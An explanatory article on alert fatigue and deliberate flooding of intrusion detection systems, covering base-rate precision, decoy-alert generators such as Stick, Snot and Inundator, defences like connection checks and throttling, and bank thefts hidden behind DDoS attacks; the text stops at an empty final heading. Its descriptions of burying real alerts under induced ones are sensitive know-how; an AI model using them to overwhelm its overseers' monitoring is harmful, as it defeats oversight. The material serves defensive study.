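# Alert fatigue and the deliberate flooding of automated detection systems

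## How detection systems raise alerts and how they are overwhelmed

Alert fatigue occurs when people receive so many alerts, most of them false or unimportant, that they respond more slowly, check less carefully or trust the alerts less. Automated detection software and instruments examine far more events than people could and pass on the suspicious ones, but there are often still too many for anyone to check. An adversary can exploit this by flooding the system, which means deliberately causing many false alerts so that the people who receive them miss a real event or reach it too late.

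Much of the research on alert fatigue and deliberate flooding comes from computer security. Organisations run intrusion detection systems, which are programs that examine network traffic or computers for signs of attack, and many employ a security operations centre, the team that receives and investigates the alerts. Burglar alarms, image detectors and the networks that monitor for nuclear tests use different sensors but have a similar weak point, because the people who check their alerts have limited time.

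### From sensor to follow-up

A sensor records events such as packets crossing a network, entries in a computer's log, or ground motion at a seismic station. A detector then compares each event with a description of what a violation looks like. *Strategic Alert Throttling for Intrusion Detection Systems* (Tedesco and Aickelin, 2005) reproduces a simple rule for Snort, a free intrusion detection system. The rule raises an alert for any UDP packet from outside that is bound for port 31337 and contains a particular sequence of twelve bytes, which identifies a Trojan horse named BackOrifice. An event either matches such a rule or doesn't. Other detectors compute a score, for instance for how unusual an action is, and raise an alert when the score exceeds a threshold the operator has chosen.

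The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* (Scarfone and Mell, 2007) describes an alert as a notification that typically carries only basic information, so administrators have to go back to the system for the rest. Somebody therefore has to spend some minutes on each alert before knowing whether it was worth examining. Triage is the process of deciding which alerts people examine, in what order, and which they drop. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes three tiers of analysts in a security operations centre. The first does the initial sorting, the second investigates and escalates, and the third hunts for threats and does forensic work. The number of alerts such a team can properly examine in a given time is its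 follow-up capacity.

Each event a detector checks has one of four outcomes. A real violation is a true positive if it raises an alert and a false negative if it doesn't. A harmless event is a false positive if it raises an alert and a true negative if it doesn't. The detection rate is the share of real violations that raise an alert, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless events that do. Testers can measure both rates in a laboratory, using events they already know to be violations or harmless.

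An analyst looking at an alert needs to know the system's precision, which is the share of alerts that are real. The remainder is the false-alert share. Some papers call this the "false alarm rate", but others use that phrase for the false positive rate. This is confusing because the same system can have a false-alert share of 98% and a false positive rate of 0.1%.

### The base rate

The gap between those two figures comes from the base rate, the share of all observed events that are real violations. Bayes' rule gives the connection:

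precision = (base rate × detection rate) ÷ [(base rate × detection rate) + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate]

The numerator is the share of all events that are real threats and raise an alert. The denominator is the share that raise an alert for any reason. When real threats are very rare, false alerts make up most of the denominator even if the detector almost never flags a harmless event.

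In 2000, Axelsson worked this out for computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, starting with a medical test. The test is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people, and one person in 10,000 has the disease. Out of a million people, 100 are sick and 99 of them test positive, but so do 9,999 of the 999,900 who are healthy. A person who tests positive therefore has only about a 1% chance of being sick. Most people guess far higher because they ignore how rare the disease is, an error called the base-rate fallacy.

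Axelsson then imagines a small computer installation, with a few tens of workstations and a couple of dozen users, that logs 1,000,000 audit records a day. It suffers two attempted intrusions a day, and each leaves traces in ten records. Twenty records in a million gives a base rate of 2 in 100,000. Suppose the detector catches every intrusion and wrongly flags only 1 harmless event in 100,000:

precision = 0.00002 ÷ (0.00002 + 0.99998 × 0.00001) ≈ 67%

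So a third of the alerts are false, even under conditions no real detector is likely to meet. Lowering the detection rate to a more realistic 70% reduces precision only modestly, to 58%. The false positive rate matters far more. Raising it to 1 in 1,000, still with perfect detection, cuts precision to about 2%. If ten records count as one event, the installation has 100,000 events a day, and at that rate the staff receive 100 false alerts and two real ones.

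The inputs are guesses, and Axelsson calls them subjective. Most alerts could still be false even if the guesses were far off. With twenty intrusions a day instead of two, and a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, five alerts in six would be false. The choice of unit also matters, because an intruder using a stolen password may leave traces in many more than ten records, which raises the base rate and gives the detector more chances to catch the intrusion.

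Axelsson also compared the target of 1 in 100,000 with published tests of detectors. Several had rates 10 to 1,000 times higher, which puts their precision roughly between 15% and 0.15%. A few came close, including the best entrant in an evaluation for the US defence research agency DARPA, but that evaluation used simulated traffic. Detectors have changed since then, but the constraint remains. Ndichu and colleagues count it as a primary cause of alert fatigue and cite one large operational environment where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a true attack.

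### What a threshold trades away

Raising the threshold reduces false alerts, but it also makes the detector miss more real events, because their scores overlap with those of harmless ones. The detection rate and the false positive rate both fall from 100%, when every event exceeds the threshold, to zero, when none does. Plotting the detection rate against the false positive rate across all thresholds gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Changing the threshold only moves the detector along its curve, so detecting more real events at the same false positive rate requires a better detector or more information.

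The table below applies a hypothetical detector to Axelsson's installation, which has 100,000 events and two intrusions a day. The middle row uses the performance Axelsson asks for. The rates in the other two rows are illustrative.

| Threshold | Detection rate | False positive rate | Real alerts per day | False alerts per day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 50% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 91% |
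| Middle | 70% | 1 in 100,000 | 1.4 | 1 | 58% |
| Low | 90% | 1 in 1,000 | 1.8 | 100 | 1.8% |

Going from the middle setting to the low one catches two more intrusions every five days and produces about 250 extra false alerts for each. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm an undetected intrusion would do and how many alerts the staff can review. Scarfone and Mell note that many organisations accept more false positives in exchange for fewer false negatives, although this takes more of their analysts' time. This makes sense while analysts can keep up. Once they can't, the extra alerts go unread and do nothing to reduce the damage from an intrusion.

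A fixed threshold also matches alerts poorly to the analysts available, because alert volumes change from day to day. Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, argue that a manually chosen threshold will usually let through too many alerts or too few. They instead rank alerts by a risk score and have analysts work down the list until their time runs out. In one of their datasets, from a testbed with simulated users, 44 of 9,186 alerts were real. A team with time for only the top tenth of the list would have found 43 of them, compared with about 29 if it had sorted by the severity label on each rule. This is a large gain from simple statistics, but analysts look only at the top of the list, which an adversary can try to fill.

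### What a flood exhausts

A flood can do its damage at several points along the chain, and the remedies differ.

Scarfone and Mell warn that a sensor may drop packets under heavy traffic, so an attack can pass without raising an alert. Logs can also fill the disk. When Tedesco and Aickelin replayed a flood from a hacking contest through an intrusion detection system, it produced 300,741 alerts and about 475 megabytes of logs. Sensors struggle with floods partly because engineers optimise for the common case. Alerts are supposed to be rare on a healthy network, so the code that writes them gets little attention. Tedesco and Aickelin found that Snort, in its preferred output mode, flushed its buffers needlessly in at least two places, which slowed down every alert. Better code and larger disks help with all these problems, but Tedesco and Aickelin point out that it is harder to increase a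 human operator's capacity.

Even when every alert arrives intact, alerts can come in faster than analysts can examine them. Suppose a team can examine 20 alerts an hour and normally receives 15, and an adversary adds 60 an hour for four hours. The backlog grows by 55 an hour and reaches 220 by the end of the flood. If the team handles alerts in order, a real alert that arrives at that point waits 11 hours. Because normal alerts keep arriving, the team can reduce the backlog by only five an hour, so it needs 44 hours to catch up. These delays occur even if the analysts work at full speed and make no mistakes. Ndichu and colleagues measure this kind of failure as the uninvestigated rate, the share of alerts on which no analyst reaches any decision.

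Operators can lose attention and trust even when few alerts are waiting. At two or three alerts a day, half of them false, an operator has ample time to investigate each one, yet Axelsson believed that the operator would soon learn to ignore them all. The evidence came from power stations, paper mills, ships and similar workplaces, because at the time nobody had run such experiments in intrusion detection. Axelsson took this evidence to mean that most operators would lose faith in a device well before half its alerts were false. Ndichu and colleagues have a separate measure for this kind of loss, the fall in an analyst's accuracy between the start of a shift and some later hour. They also describe how analysts cope with a long run of worthless alerts in ways that shorten the queue but create blind spots: they suppress whole classes of alerts, skim by severity, and rely too heavily on the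 scores their tools assign.

A claimed solution may fix only part of the problem. Faster hardware keeps a sensor running but may pass the whole flood of alerts to the analysts. Extra staff shorten the queue but don't improve precision, so analysts have as much reason to distrust the alerts as before.

### Overload, flooding and evasion

Most overload is unintentional. Uetz and colleagues give everyday causes such as a misconfigured machine, a change in normal working patterns, an administrative job that triggers the same rule at the same time every night, and a program that checks for updates over an unencrypted connection. These alerts tend to come in large numbers from one or very few rules, often at regular intervals, so an administrator who finds the source can fix it or mute the rule. At the company where the researchers recorded data, six rules produced 15,060 alerts in a week, and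 only 1,866 came from the attack the researchers had staged.

An intruder can take advantage of existing false alarms without causing more. Axelsson repeats a piece of security lore, citing a 1948 source, that the best time to get past an ordinary electronic alarm is during normal working hours, when the staff are used to false alarms and will probably ignore one more.

In a flooding attack, the adversary generates the excess alerts deliberately. Scarfone and Mell call this technique "blinding". The attacker sends traffic crafted to trigger many alerts in a short time, often with no intention of harming its apparent targets, while running the real attack separately. Either the detection system fails, or the alerts for the real attack go unnoticed among the rest. The diversion can also be a genuine attack on something less important, such as a conspicuous attack on a public web server while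 the intruder moves between machines inside the network. *Adversarial attacks against intrusion detection systems* (Corona, Giacinto and Roli, 2013) points out that a detector is part of the computing infrastructure, so the adversaries it is meant to detect can attack it too.

In evasion, unlike flooding, the attacker changes the format or timing of an attack so that it has the same effect but raises no alert, for example by encoding text in a way that the target computer can decode and the detector cannot. *Attack Strength vs. Detectability Dilemma in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2018) sets out a similar taxonomy for attacks on machine learning, in which "integrity" attacks increase false negatives and "availability" attacks, the counterpart of denial of service, increase false positives. Flooding fits this taxonomy a little awkwardly because its method belongs to the availability class,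 but the flooder usually wants the result of an integrity attack, a real event that nobody acts on.

Testing the detector alone can reveal a successful evasion, because there is no alert and the detection rate falls, but it will not reveal a successful flood. The detector may well have raised an alert for the real attack, and so scored perfectly, even if that alert is buried in a log or far down a queue. The test therefore has to include the people who review alerts and the hours they have.

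Evasion and flooding also call for opposite changes to detection rules. Axelsson observes that a more general signature catches more variations of an attack but produces more false positives. Broadening rules to prevent evasion presumably also gives a flooder more ways to trigger alerts, while narrowing them to limit flooding makes evasion easier.

### Why induced alerts break the calculation

The base-rate calculation treats the false positive rate as a fixed property of the detector. Harmless events arrive, a small and steady fraction of them trip a rule by chance, and the daily number of false alerts stays near an average. A manager can hire for that average and add a margin for bad days. An induced alert, meaning a false alert that an adversary has caused on purpose, does not follow this pattern. Its number is a choice, and it enters the calculation as a separate term:

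precision = real alerts ÷ (real alerts + accidental false alerts + induced alerts)

In Axelsson's best case, the detector raises two real alerts and one accidental false alert each day. Adding 100 induced alerts a day reduces precision from 67% to about 2%, as if the false positive rate had risen about a hundredfold, although the rate on ordinary traffic is unchanged. Eliminating the accidental false alerts would not help, because precision would still be about 2%.

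In the example, an ordinary event has a 1 in 100,000 chance of raising an alert, but a packet that a flooder builds to match a known rule raises one nearly every time. Tools such as Stick (2001) could take the rules directly from Snort's public files. The flooder also chooses when the alerts arrive. Accidental false alerts are unrelated to the timing of a real attack, so on most days analysts have spare capacity when a real alert arrives. A flooder can use up that capacity by inducing false alerts during the attack.

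The usual defences against accidental noise are much less effective against deliberate flooding for the same reason. Raising the threshold removes slightly suspicious events, but a decoy copied from a real attack pattern can score as high as the attack itself, and a stealthy intrusion may well be the first event removed. Muting a noisy rule is sensible when a broken machine is triggering it, but if an adversary is responsible, muting the rule turns off detection for whatever it covered. Blocking the source is difficult if the attacker puts random values into the address fields of each packet, as Tedesco and Aickelin describe.

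Attackers can also exploit the ranking of alerts. Two of the features that Uetz and colleagues found most useful for ranking were a burst of alerts on one host and many different rules firing there within an hour. Both separate real attacks from accidental noise quite well, but an attacker with a list of the rules can produce both deliberately. Uetz and colleagues acknowledge that adversaries might trigger unrelated high-risk alerts as cover, but argue that this works equally well where nobody ranks alerts. They did not measure this, and the claim may be too generous to ranking. Analysts who clear alerts in order of arrival eventually reach the real one, whereas in a ranked list it can stay below the cut-off for as long as the flood lasts.

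*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999), an earlier version of the article, notes that setting a threshold optimally requires knowing how the measured features are distributed both when the system runs undisturbed and when it is under attack. A defender can estimate the first distribution from past records, but the flooder largely controls the second and can change it after the threshold is set.

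## Stick, the 2001 tool that flooded intrusion detectors with false alerts

In early 2001 Coretez Giovanni, of the US company Endeavor Systems, built Stick, a program that sends network packets designed to trigger alerts from an intrusion detection system. Giovanni's *Fun with Packets* describes Stick as a denial-of-service attack, which overloads a service until nobody can use it. Such attacks normally target a computer or a network, but Stick targeted "the human processes that support intrusion detection".

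Giovanni reasoned that organisations hire for a normal load of alerts, so anyone who can create alerts at will can overwhelm their staff. He used Stick to stress-test detection systems and firewalls, and hoped publishing the method would push vendors to improve their products.

### How Stick turned published rules into false alerts

A detection rule has to describe a suspicious packet precisely enough for software to recognise it, so someone else can use the rule to build a matching packet. For example, a program can trigger the BackOrifice alert without attacking anything by sending a UDP packet to the right port with the twelve bytes the rule looks for and random values everywhere else.

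Snort's rules were public, and Giovanni noticed that their format was in effect a small programming language, so he wrote a compiler for it. Stick reads a file of rules and produces a program with one function for each rule, then runs these functions in random order with a forged source address on each packet. A fixed set of decoys would have been easy to filter out, so he made sure anyone could rebuild the tool from the latest rules.

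Stick also relied on a shortcut in the detectors. Most internet traffic uses TCP, in which two computers exchange three short messages, called a handshake, before either sends data. Many detectors of the time saved processing power by judging each packet alone, without checking whether a handshake had taken place. A lone data packet therefore raised an alert even though the receiving computer would have discarded it. Because the sender didn't need a reply, the source address could be false. Giovanni blamed vendors for competing on speed, and designers for considering false positives only in normal traffic.

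In his own tests, Stick caused over 450 alerts within two seconds and drove the sensor's processor to 100%, leaving the sensor too busy to respond to the keyboard command that should have stopped it. He put the rate at about 250 alerts a second in *Re: Stick DOS*, a post to a security mailing list under the name Cortez (2001). Snort, running on Linux, started dropping packets. RealSecure, a commercial detector from Internet Security Systems (ISS), failed two seconds into the attack, a result he said he had repeated many times.

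These figures are the author's own, and he gives few details of the machines or the traffic, so they are best treated as rough estimates. Even if they are far off, Stick would still produce alerts much faster than people could examine them. A team that can examine 20 alerts an hour would need more than 22 hours to work through what Stick produced in two seconds. The sender needs little bandwidth. If the packets averaged 100 bytes, 250 a second would use about 200 kilobits a second, roughly an eighth of a T1 line, a common business connection in 2001.

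### What the vendors fixed

The National Infrastructure Protection Center, the FBI's computer-crime unit, issued a warning in March 2001. The centre did not name Stick in the notice, reproduced in LinuxSecurity's *NIPC Alert*, and said it was still checking the information. Krebs (2001), in *Intrusion Detection Systems*, linked the notice to a group called 8th Port, which was offering to lend the tool to vendors and had no plans to release it publicly any time soon. LinuxSecurity's *stick causes an anti hacking panic* summarises a ZDNet story in which some people attributed the warning to bureaucratic panic.

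Giovanni had already sent the code to ISS and agreed to delay a public release for a couple of months. By 18 March, ISS had two fixes for RealSecure, according to a press report that a mailing-list moderator, writing as security curmudgeon (2001), forwarded in *IDS Stress Test Utility called 'Stick'*. The moderator objected to the report's phrase "malicious coders" because the people behind Stick had shared it only with vendors.

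The fixes probably did nothing for the analysts. In *Re: Patch for stick*, Roesch (2001), who wrote Snort, guessed that ISS had only stopped its sensor from failing and had not added any real checking of connections, though he was guessing about a competitor's closed code. He reasoned that a closed product can look for quirks in the packets that one tool produces, such as a telltale header value, and keep the check secret. Snort's code was open, so attackers would have read any such countermeasure and changed their packets.

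Some specialists were unimpressed by Stick. In *Re: Stick DOS*, Brumley (2001), a member of Stanford's computer security staff, compared it to ringing a neighbour's doorbell and running away, and said his own packet generator worked in much the same way. Forging packets was an old technique, but Stick added a way to generate the decoys automatically from the defender's own rules, so the user didn't have to know what the rules meant.

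According to Snort's FAQ (2002), a flood of alerts will tell a good analyst that someone is trying to sneak past. That is probably true of a flood as large as Stick's, but the analyst still has to find the real alert in it, and might not notice a smaller stream of decoys. Patton, Yurcik and Doss (2001), in *An Achilles' Heel in Signature-Based IDS*, were more worried about these smaller streams, which they called "squealing". They had independently built a tool that could imitate almost every Snort rule they tried, several hundred in all. They suggested that an intruder could use squealing to hide an attack, frame an innocent party by forging its address, or discredit the logs as evidence. An intruder could also repeat one harmless pattern until the administrator dismissed it, then use that pattern for a real attack. Software filters that learn to ignore repeated alerts may be vulnerable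 to this last method too.

### Snot, Sneeze and Mucus

Other generators appeared at about the same time. Snot, by a programmer known as Sniph, also read Snort's rule files. According to its README, quoted in *RE: Test scripts for NIDS* (Arndt, 2004), Snot randomises everything a rule leaves open so that nobody can easily write a rule to detect it. The README suggests using the tool to evade detection or just to keep the monitoring staff busy. In August 2001, *Sneeze v 1.0 released* (Bailey, 2001) announced another generator, intended for testing, which Bailey and a colleague had written in Perl the previous Friday.

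In 2003, Mutz, Vigna and Kemmerer turned the method into a systematic test in *An Experience Developing an IDS Stimulator for the Black-Box Testing*. They first tried Snot against a newer version of Snort, but Snot triggered the correct alert for only 528 of 1,212 rules because the rule language had changed. So they wrote their own tool, Mucus, and ran it 100 times on an isolated network of four computers, at ten packets a second. The table shows how many rules Mucus could trigger reliably with Snort's connection check off and on.

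| Protocol | Rules in Snort 1.8.6 | Triggered, check off | Triggered, check on |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 948 | 739 | 0 |
| UDP | 136 | 130 | 130 |
| ICMP | 128 | 80 | 80 |
| IP | 31 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,243 | 949 | 210 |

The zero for IP rules reflects a gap in Mucus, which could not generate that kind of traffic.

The researchers then sent the same packets to Net Prowler, a commercial detector from Symantec, which raised alerts for only about 101 of the 949 decoys on average. To check whether this reflected resistance to flooding, they launched seven real attacks. Snort detected all seven, and Net Prowler missed five. In most cases, Net Prowler had raised no alert for the decoys because it had no working rule for the attack. It ignored a decoy and still detected the real attack only once. Counting false alerts during a flood is therefore a poor test of a detector unless the test also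 measures its detection rate.

Mucus also exposed a way to disguise an attack as something trivial. Snort 1.8.6 stopped at the first rule a packet matched. Mutz and colleagues took a working attack on a time server, added 13 characters from a low-priority rule and set the port number to match. The attack still succeeded, but when the rules were in a certain order, Snort reported it as minor activity by a Trojan horse. An analyst with a long queue who looked only at high-priority alerts would not have opened it.

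### Checking that a connection exists

Roesch responded to Stick and Snot with stream4, a component for Snort that he announced in June 2001. *RE: Stream4 and other stuff* (Nilsen, 2001) reproduces his message. Stream4 keeps a table of current TCP connections, so an operator can set Snort to raise alerts only for TCP packets that belong to a connection with a completed handshake, or at least one in which both sides have sent packets.

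Tedesco and Aickelin (2013), in *Adaptive Alert Throttling for Intrusion Detection Systems*, compare flooding a detector that doesn't check for a completed handshake to picking up a telephone and starting to talk. With the check on, the caller has to find a working number, dial it and wait for an answer. The flooder must find a machine on the monitored network that will respond, and send at least three packets instead of one. A forged source address normally stops working too, because the reply goes to that address and the handshake never finishes.

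In the Mucus tests, checking for a TCP handshake made all 739 TCP decoys useless, but the 210 others worked as before because UDP and ICMP have no handshake to check. Some real attacks also fit in a single packet, so the rules that detect them can't require a connection. In the exchange that Roesch was answering, another Snort contributor, Max Vision, pointed out that a firewall can drop forged traffic before it reaches the detector, but that this doesn't help an organisation running a public UDP service such as a DNS server, which looks up internet addresses and has to accept queries from strangers.

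The check also uses memory. Roesch estimated that stream4 could follow more than 64,000 connections at once, and by default it aggressively discarded inactive ones after reaching eight megabytes. A flooder could presumably try to fill the connection table instead of the alert log. Alerting on every stray packet doesn't help either. Roesch (2001), in *Re: spp_stream4 preprocessor problem*, made those alerts optional within a month because ordinary computers break the TCP rules quite often. Cisco advises against them in *State-Related TCP Exploits*, a manual page that still names Stick and Snot, because they would quickly overload the system.

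Extra code that handles an attacker's packets can itself have flaws. CERT Coordination Center's *Heap overflow in Snort "stream4" preprocessor* (2003) describes a flaw in the component that protected Snort from floods. The flaw let a remote attacker run programs on the sensor, typically with full administrator rights.

Flooders could also make real connections. Inundator, which appeared in 2010 under the name bindshell.nl, scans its targets for open TCP ports and chooses Snort rules that fit each port. It then sends harmless requests containing text those rules flag through Tor, a network that hides the sender's address. A real service answers on each port, so the connection is genuine and passes the check. The flooder can no longer use false addresses at will and has to complete a connection for each decoy, but several workers can do this in parallel for as long as the user likes.

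Inundator's developers suggest running it before, during and after a real attack to bury any alerts. They publish no measurements, and they expect well-written rules to produce few or no false alerts. Stick, Snot, Mucus and Inundator are demonstrations and testing tools, and their existence is not evidence that criminals used them. In 2001, Patton and colleagues found it difficult to say whether anyone was exploiting the weakness. Each theft or breach in which staff missed real alerts has to be judged on its own evidence.

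### Checking whether an attack succeeded

A genuine connection can still carry a harmless imitation of an attack, so another remedy is to check the target. *Announcement: Alert Verification for Snort* (Kruegel, 2003) presented an extension that responds to an alert by probing the target for the weakness the attack would exploit. If the target doesn't have it, Snort discards the alert or gives it a low priority. Kruegel, Robertson and Vigna (2004) built this with Nessus, a program that scans computers for known weaknesses. *ATLANTIDES* (Bolzoni, Crispo and Etalle, 2007) avoids the probe by looking for anomalies in what the server sends back. An attack that makes a server leak data should produce unusual output, whereas an Inundator request would mostly get an ordinary page or an error.

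This is much harder to flood because decoys must target machines that really are vulnerable or, in the second design, make a server respond strangely. An attacker who can do that is close to having a real attack. But with active probing, thousands of alerts would set off thousands of scans unless the system stored earlier results. And if the scanner has no check for the weakness being exploited, a successful attack may look like a failed one.

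Failed attacks can also be informative. An administrator may want to know that someone is trying DNS server exploits on an ordinary workstation. If the attempt comes from a machine inside the network, an intruder may already control that machine. Lowering the priority of unverified alerts therefore seems safer than deleting them, although during a flood the two may have much the same effect.

### Throttling repeated alerts

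Tedesco and Aickelin limited the number of alerts instead, using a token bucket filter, a standard method for controlling the flow of data. The filter adds tokens to a bucket at a fixed rate until the bucket is full, and each alert uses up one token to get through. The bucket fills during quiet periods, so a short burst of alerts can all get through. In a long flood, the tokens run out and alerts get through only as fast as new tokens arrive.

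They tested this on the hacking-contest flood, which contained 587,482 attack packets in 80 seconds. The filter allowed one alert a second and stored up to ten tokens. It cut their detector's output from 300,299 alerts and about 472 megabytes of data to 109 alerts and 172 kilobytes. Doubling the number of packets would not double the log, because the token rate is fixed.

The sensor and its disk are clearly safe in this test, but a real alert could easily be lost. Only about one alert in 2,750 got through, so a real one subject to the same filter during the flood would have had roughly that chance of getting through. Tedesco and Aickelin therefore propose compressing the excess alerts instead of dropping them. The system stores one copy and a count, such as "this alert repeated 5,000 times", and can add the exact time of each repetition. For the contest recording, the version with times would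 need 755 kilobytes, about 1/625 of the original size. If all the alerts are identical, nothing is lost and an analyst can deal with the whole run at once. Stick varies the addresses, so the system must store those differences too, and an analyst who sees only the summary could overlook the one entry that matters.

The contest flood was also an easy case because it repeated a single kind of attack, while Stick spread its alerts over the whole rule set. If Stick sent 250 alerts a second across the 949 rules that Mucus could trigger, each rule would fire about once every four seconds, so a limit of one alert per second on each rule would let the entire flood through. Applying the same limit to all alerts combined would reduce the flood, but it would also discard real alerts of every kind and still leave 3,600 alerts an hour, far too many for a small team.

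In their 2005 version, Tedesco and Aickelin tried to protect the important alerts by adding an attack graph, a map of the steps an intruder could take through the network's known weaknesses. Each step gets its own filter, so a flood at one step shouldn't remove the alert that shows the intruder reaching the next. The replayed flood fell from 300,741 alerts to 696. They concluded that key attacks would not be missed, but the experiment couldn't show this. Tedesco and Aickelin acknowledge in *Data Reduction in Intrusion Alert Correlation* (2008) that the recording contained no multi-step attacks, so they had to add plausible consequences by hand. They also concede that irrelevant alerts can still make the graphs very confusing.

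### Which rules still create needless work

These remedies all leave the detection rules unchanged, but some rules fire far more easily than others. In *Ruling the Unruly*, Teuwen and Zambon (2025) studied about 30 million alerts from two customers of a commercial security operations centre over 390 days. The centre reported 42 incidents in that period, counting only attacks in which at least one step had succeeded. About 80% of the rules that fired did so less than once a day, and a small minority caused most of the work.

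The researchers examined 54 noisy rules and drew up six design principles with help from two experienced rule writers. Four are meant to reduce false alerts. Under these, a rule should match the malicious behaviour itself instead of something loosely associated with it, fire only when the attack succeeds, limit repeated alerts, and exempt known harmless software. The other two are meant to catch variations of an attack by matching a more general pattern and looking for it in more places.

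One of the noisy rules, which relies on a loose association, fires when a program identifies itself as "Go-http-client", the default name for web software written in the Go language. Some malware uses that name, but so do ordinary programs, and a single one can set off the rule with every request. Another rule reports any attempt to open the administrator page of ColdFusion, a web server product, even on machines that don't run ColdFusion. Teuwen and Zambon suggest waiting for the server's reply and alerting only if it grants access.

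They then compared 182 rules statistically. Among the 81 rules for attacks on public-facing software, those that matched the malicious behaviour directly each caused an estimated 0.10 false alerts a day, compared with 0.51 for the others, but the model fitted this group poorly. Among rules for Log4j, a logging program with a notorious flaw, checking whether an attack had succeeded was associated with 36% fewer false alerts, and throttling was associated with 99% fewer, but that group had only nine rules. More general patterns increased the workload in three of the six groups, the trade-off Axelsson had described. Exceptions had no significant effect, possibly because so few rules had any.

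The practical trial was more convincing. A senior analyst rewrote some of the noisiest rules, and the centre ran the old and new versions side by side for 27 days. The new rules raised 167,245 fewer alerts, a 98% reduction. On a public dataset of recorded attacks, they still detected every type of successful attack that the originals had, in one case with 3 alerts instead of 320. By design, they no longer reported a failed password-guessing attack.

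Nobody tried to flood the new rules, so their resistance to an attacker is only inferred. A rule that waits for a server to grant access should be harder to trigger falsely than one that looks for a name in a request, which a flooder can trigger with a line of text. Limiting alerts to one per source should help only if the connection check stops the flooder from inventing sources. Teuwen and Zambon note that exceptions may even help an attacker who knows them, because the attacker can imitate the harmless software. Many rules remain easy to flood. The researchers' automated estimate is that 96% of the rules in the open and commercial collections the centre uses lack adequate throttling, and 62% rely on loose associations.

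Many centres delete old rules to reduce noise, which would also give a flooder fewer rules to trigger. At this centre, however, rules not updated for more than two years were the only ones to detect 10 of the 42 incidents. One of them, last revised in 2014 to find the Zeus malware, had caused barely any work since then when it caught a different infection that used a similar technique.

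## Thefts and breaches in which real alerts were buried

In the best-documented cases, thieves hid their thefts behind distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, which flood a website with junk traffic from many hijacked computers. They mostly didn't generate the false intrusion alerts that Stick's author had in mind. When a bank's website goes down, the alerts about it are true, and staff use their follow-up capacity on a real emergency while a quieter theft goes through elsewhere.

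This is flooding only in a loose sense, since the attacker causes one large problem instead of many small false ones. No rule had misfired, so better detection rules would not have helped.

### Bank thefts behind website attacks

Peretti and DePalo (2013), writing for the law firm Alston & Bird, trace the technique to late 2011. The FBI's *Fraud Alert* (September 2012), issued with the banking industry's information-sharing centre, describes how the thefts worked. Criminals emailed malware to bank employees and recorded their passwords. They then logged in outside business hours, read the manuals for the payment system, looked through customers' accounts and wired between $400,000 and $900,000 abroad. In at least one case they first raised the customer's transfer limit. DDoS attacks also hit some of the banks' websites before and after the transfers.

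The FBI judged that these attacks were "likely used as a distraction". In most cases, staff can stop a fraudulent wire transfer only if they spot it immediately, so a flood doesn't have to keep them busy for long. Dirtjumper, one of the DDoS kits involved, sold on criminal forums for only about $200. Still, the distraction may not often have decided whether a theft succeeded. Most of the failed transfers the FBI knew about failed only because the thieves entered the account details incorrectly, which suggests that the banks' checks were already weak.

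The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, issued a second warning that December. It noted that criminals had used DDoS attacks to distract staff, to stop customers from reporting suspected fraud and to block the alerts that banks send to customers (OCC, 2012). A bank could therefore detect a suspicious transfer and try to alert the customer, but get no reply.

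The clearest example from the customer's side is GameOver Zeus, a network of infected computers that a group of mainly Russian and Ukrainian criminals ran from 2011 to 2014. *GameOver ZeuS* (Sandee, 2015), a paper from the Dutch security company Fox-IT, describes how the malware changed the bank's web pages inside the victim's browser. After typing in a password, the victim saw a "please wait" message while a criminal used the password to log in. If the bank asked for another code, the criminal made the same request appear on the victim's screen. Afterwards the victim usually got an error message meant to discourage them from logging in again for a while.

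For large thefts, the group might also launch a DDoS attack on the bank's website or part of the login system. The victim then couldn't check the account and had trouble reaching the bank by phone, because many other customers were calling about the same outage. The bank was also in enough disorder that the transfer might go unnoticed.

Thieves could keep a flood from blocking their own transfer by making the transfer first. *Gameover Zeus* (Sandee, Werner and Peterson, 2015), a conference talk whose third speaker came from the FBI, lists the stages of the fraud in order: the wire transfer, the DDoS attack, then the withdrawal of the money. That order avoids a problem raised by a commentator named Paquette in Infosecurity Magazine's *Zeus gets a little help from DDoS to defraud consumers, banks*, who objected that a DDoS attack launched before the transfer would prevent the bank from making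 it. In the explanation that puzzled Paquette, the FBI said that the flood was also believed to stop banks from reversing transfers they had found. A few hours' delay would help the thieves a lot, because some of the money went straight to jewellery shops, where an accomplice collected the goods in person. Even an early flood needn't block the transfer if the thieves are using an employee's login and the bank's payment system doesn't depend on its public website.

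### The Christmas Eve theft from Ascent Builders

The most detailed public account of a single theft is about Ascent Builders, a construction firm in Sacramento, California. According to Krebs on Security (2013), a security news site, the firm's controller tried to check its accounts at Bank of the West on the morning of 24 December 2012. Malware on her computer blocked the page and displayed a notice that the bank would be offline for 24 hours. The firm called the bank, which said everything was fine.

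Around midday the thieves began moving money out. Soon after the first batch of transfers, a DDoS attack took the bank's website offline. More unauthorised transfers followed on 26 December. Ascent learned of the theft that morning from the journalist Brian Krebs, who had interviewed one of the people the thieves had recruited to pass the money on. There were 62 of these recruits in the United States, and most received between $4,000 and $9,000. Five transfers of $80,000 to $100,000 each made up roughly half of the total, which was more than $900,000. By February the bank had recovered about half the money, and the firm's president expected to get back a good deal more.

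A law enforcement official working on the case confirmed anonymously that the bank was under a DDoS attack at the time of the robbery. The FBI declined to comment, and the bank did not reply. Krebs attributed the method to gangs using GameOver Zeus because it matched their pattern, but he could not tell which network of computers had sent the traffic.

The flood is well supported and its purpose is a reasonable inference, but it is much less certain that it made any difference. The most obvious missed warning, the firm's phone call about a website that was supposedly down, came before both the theft and the flood. There is no public record of a fraud alert that bank staff received and failed to open, or of what they were doing that afternoon. It was also Christmas Eve, when a bank might well be short of staff anyway. The transfers on 26 December went through two days after the flood began,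 which looks more like a general failure to notice than a brief distraction.

### How often a flood and a theft belong together

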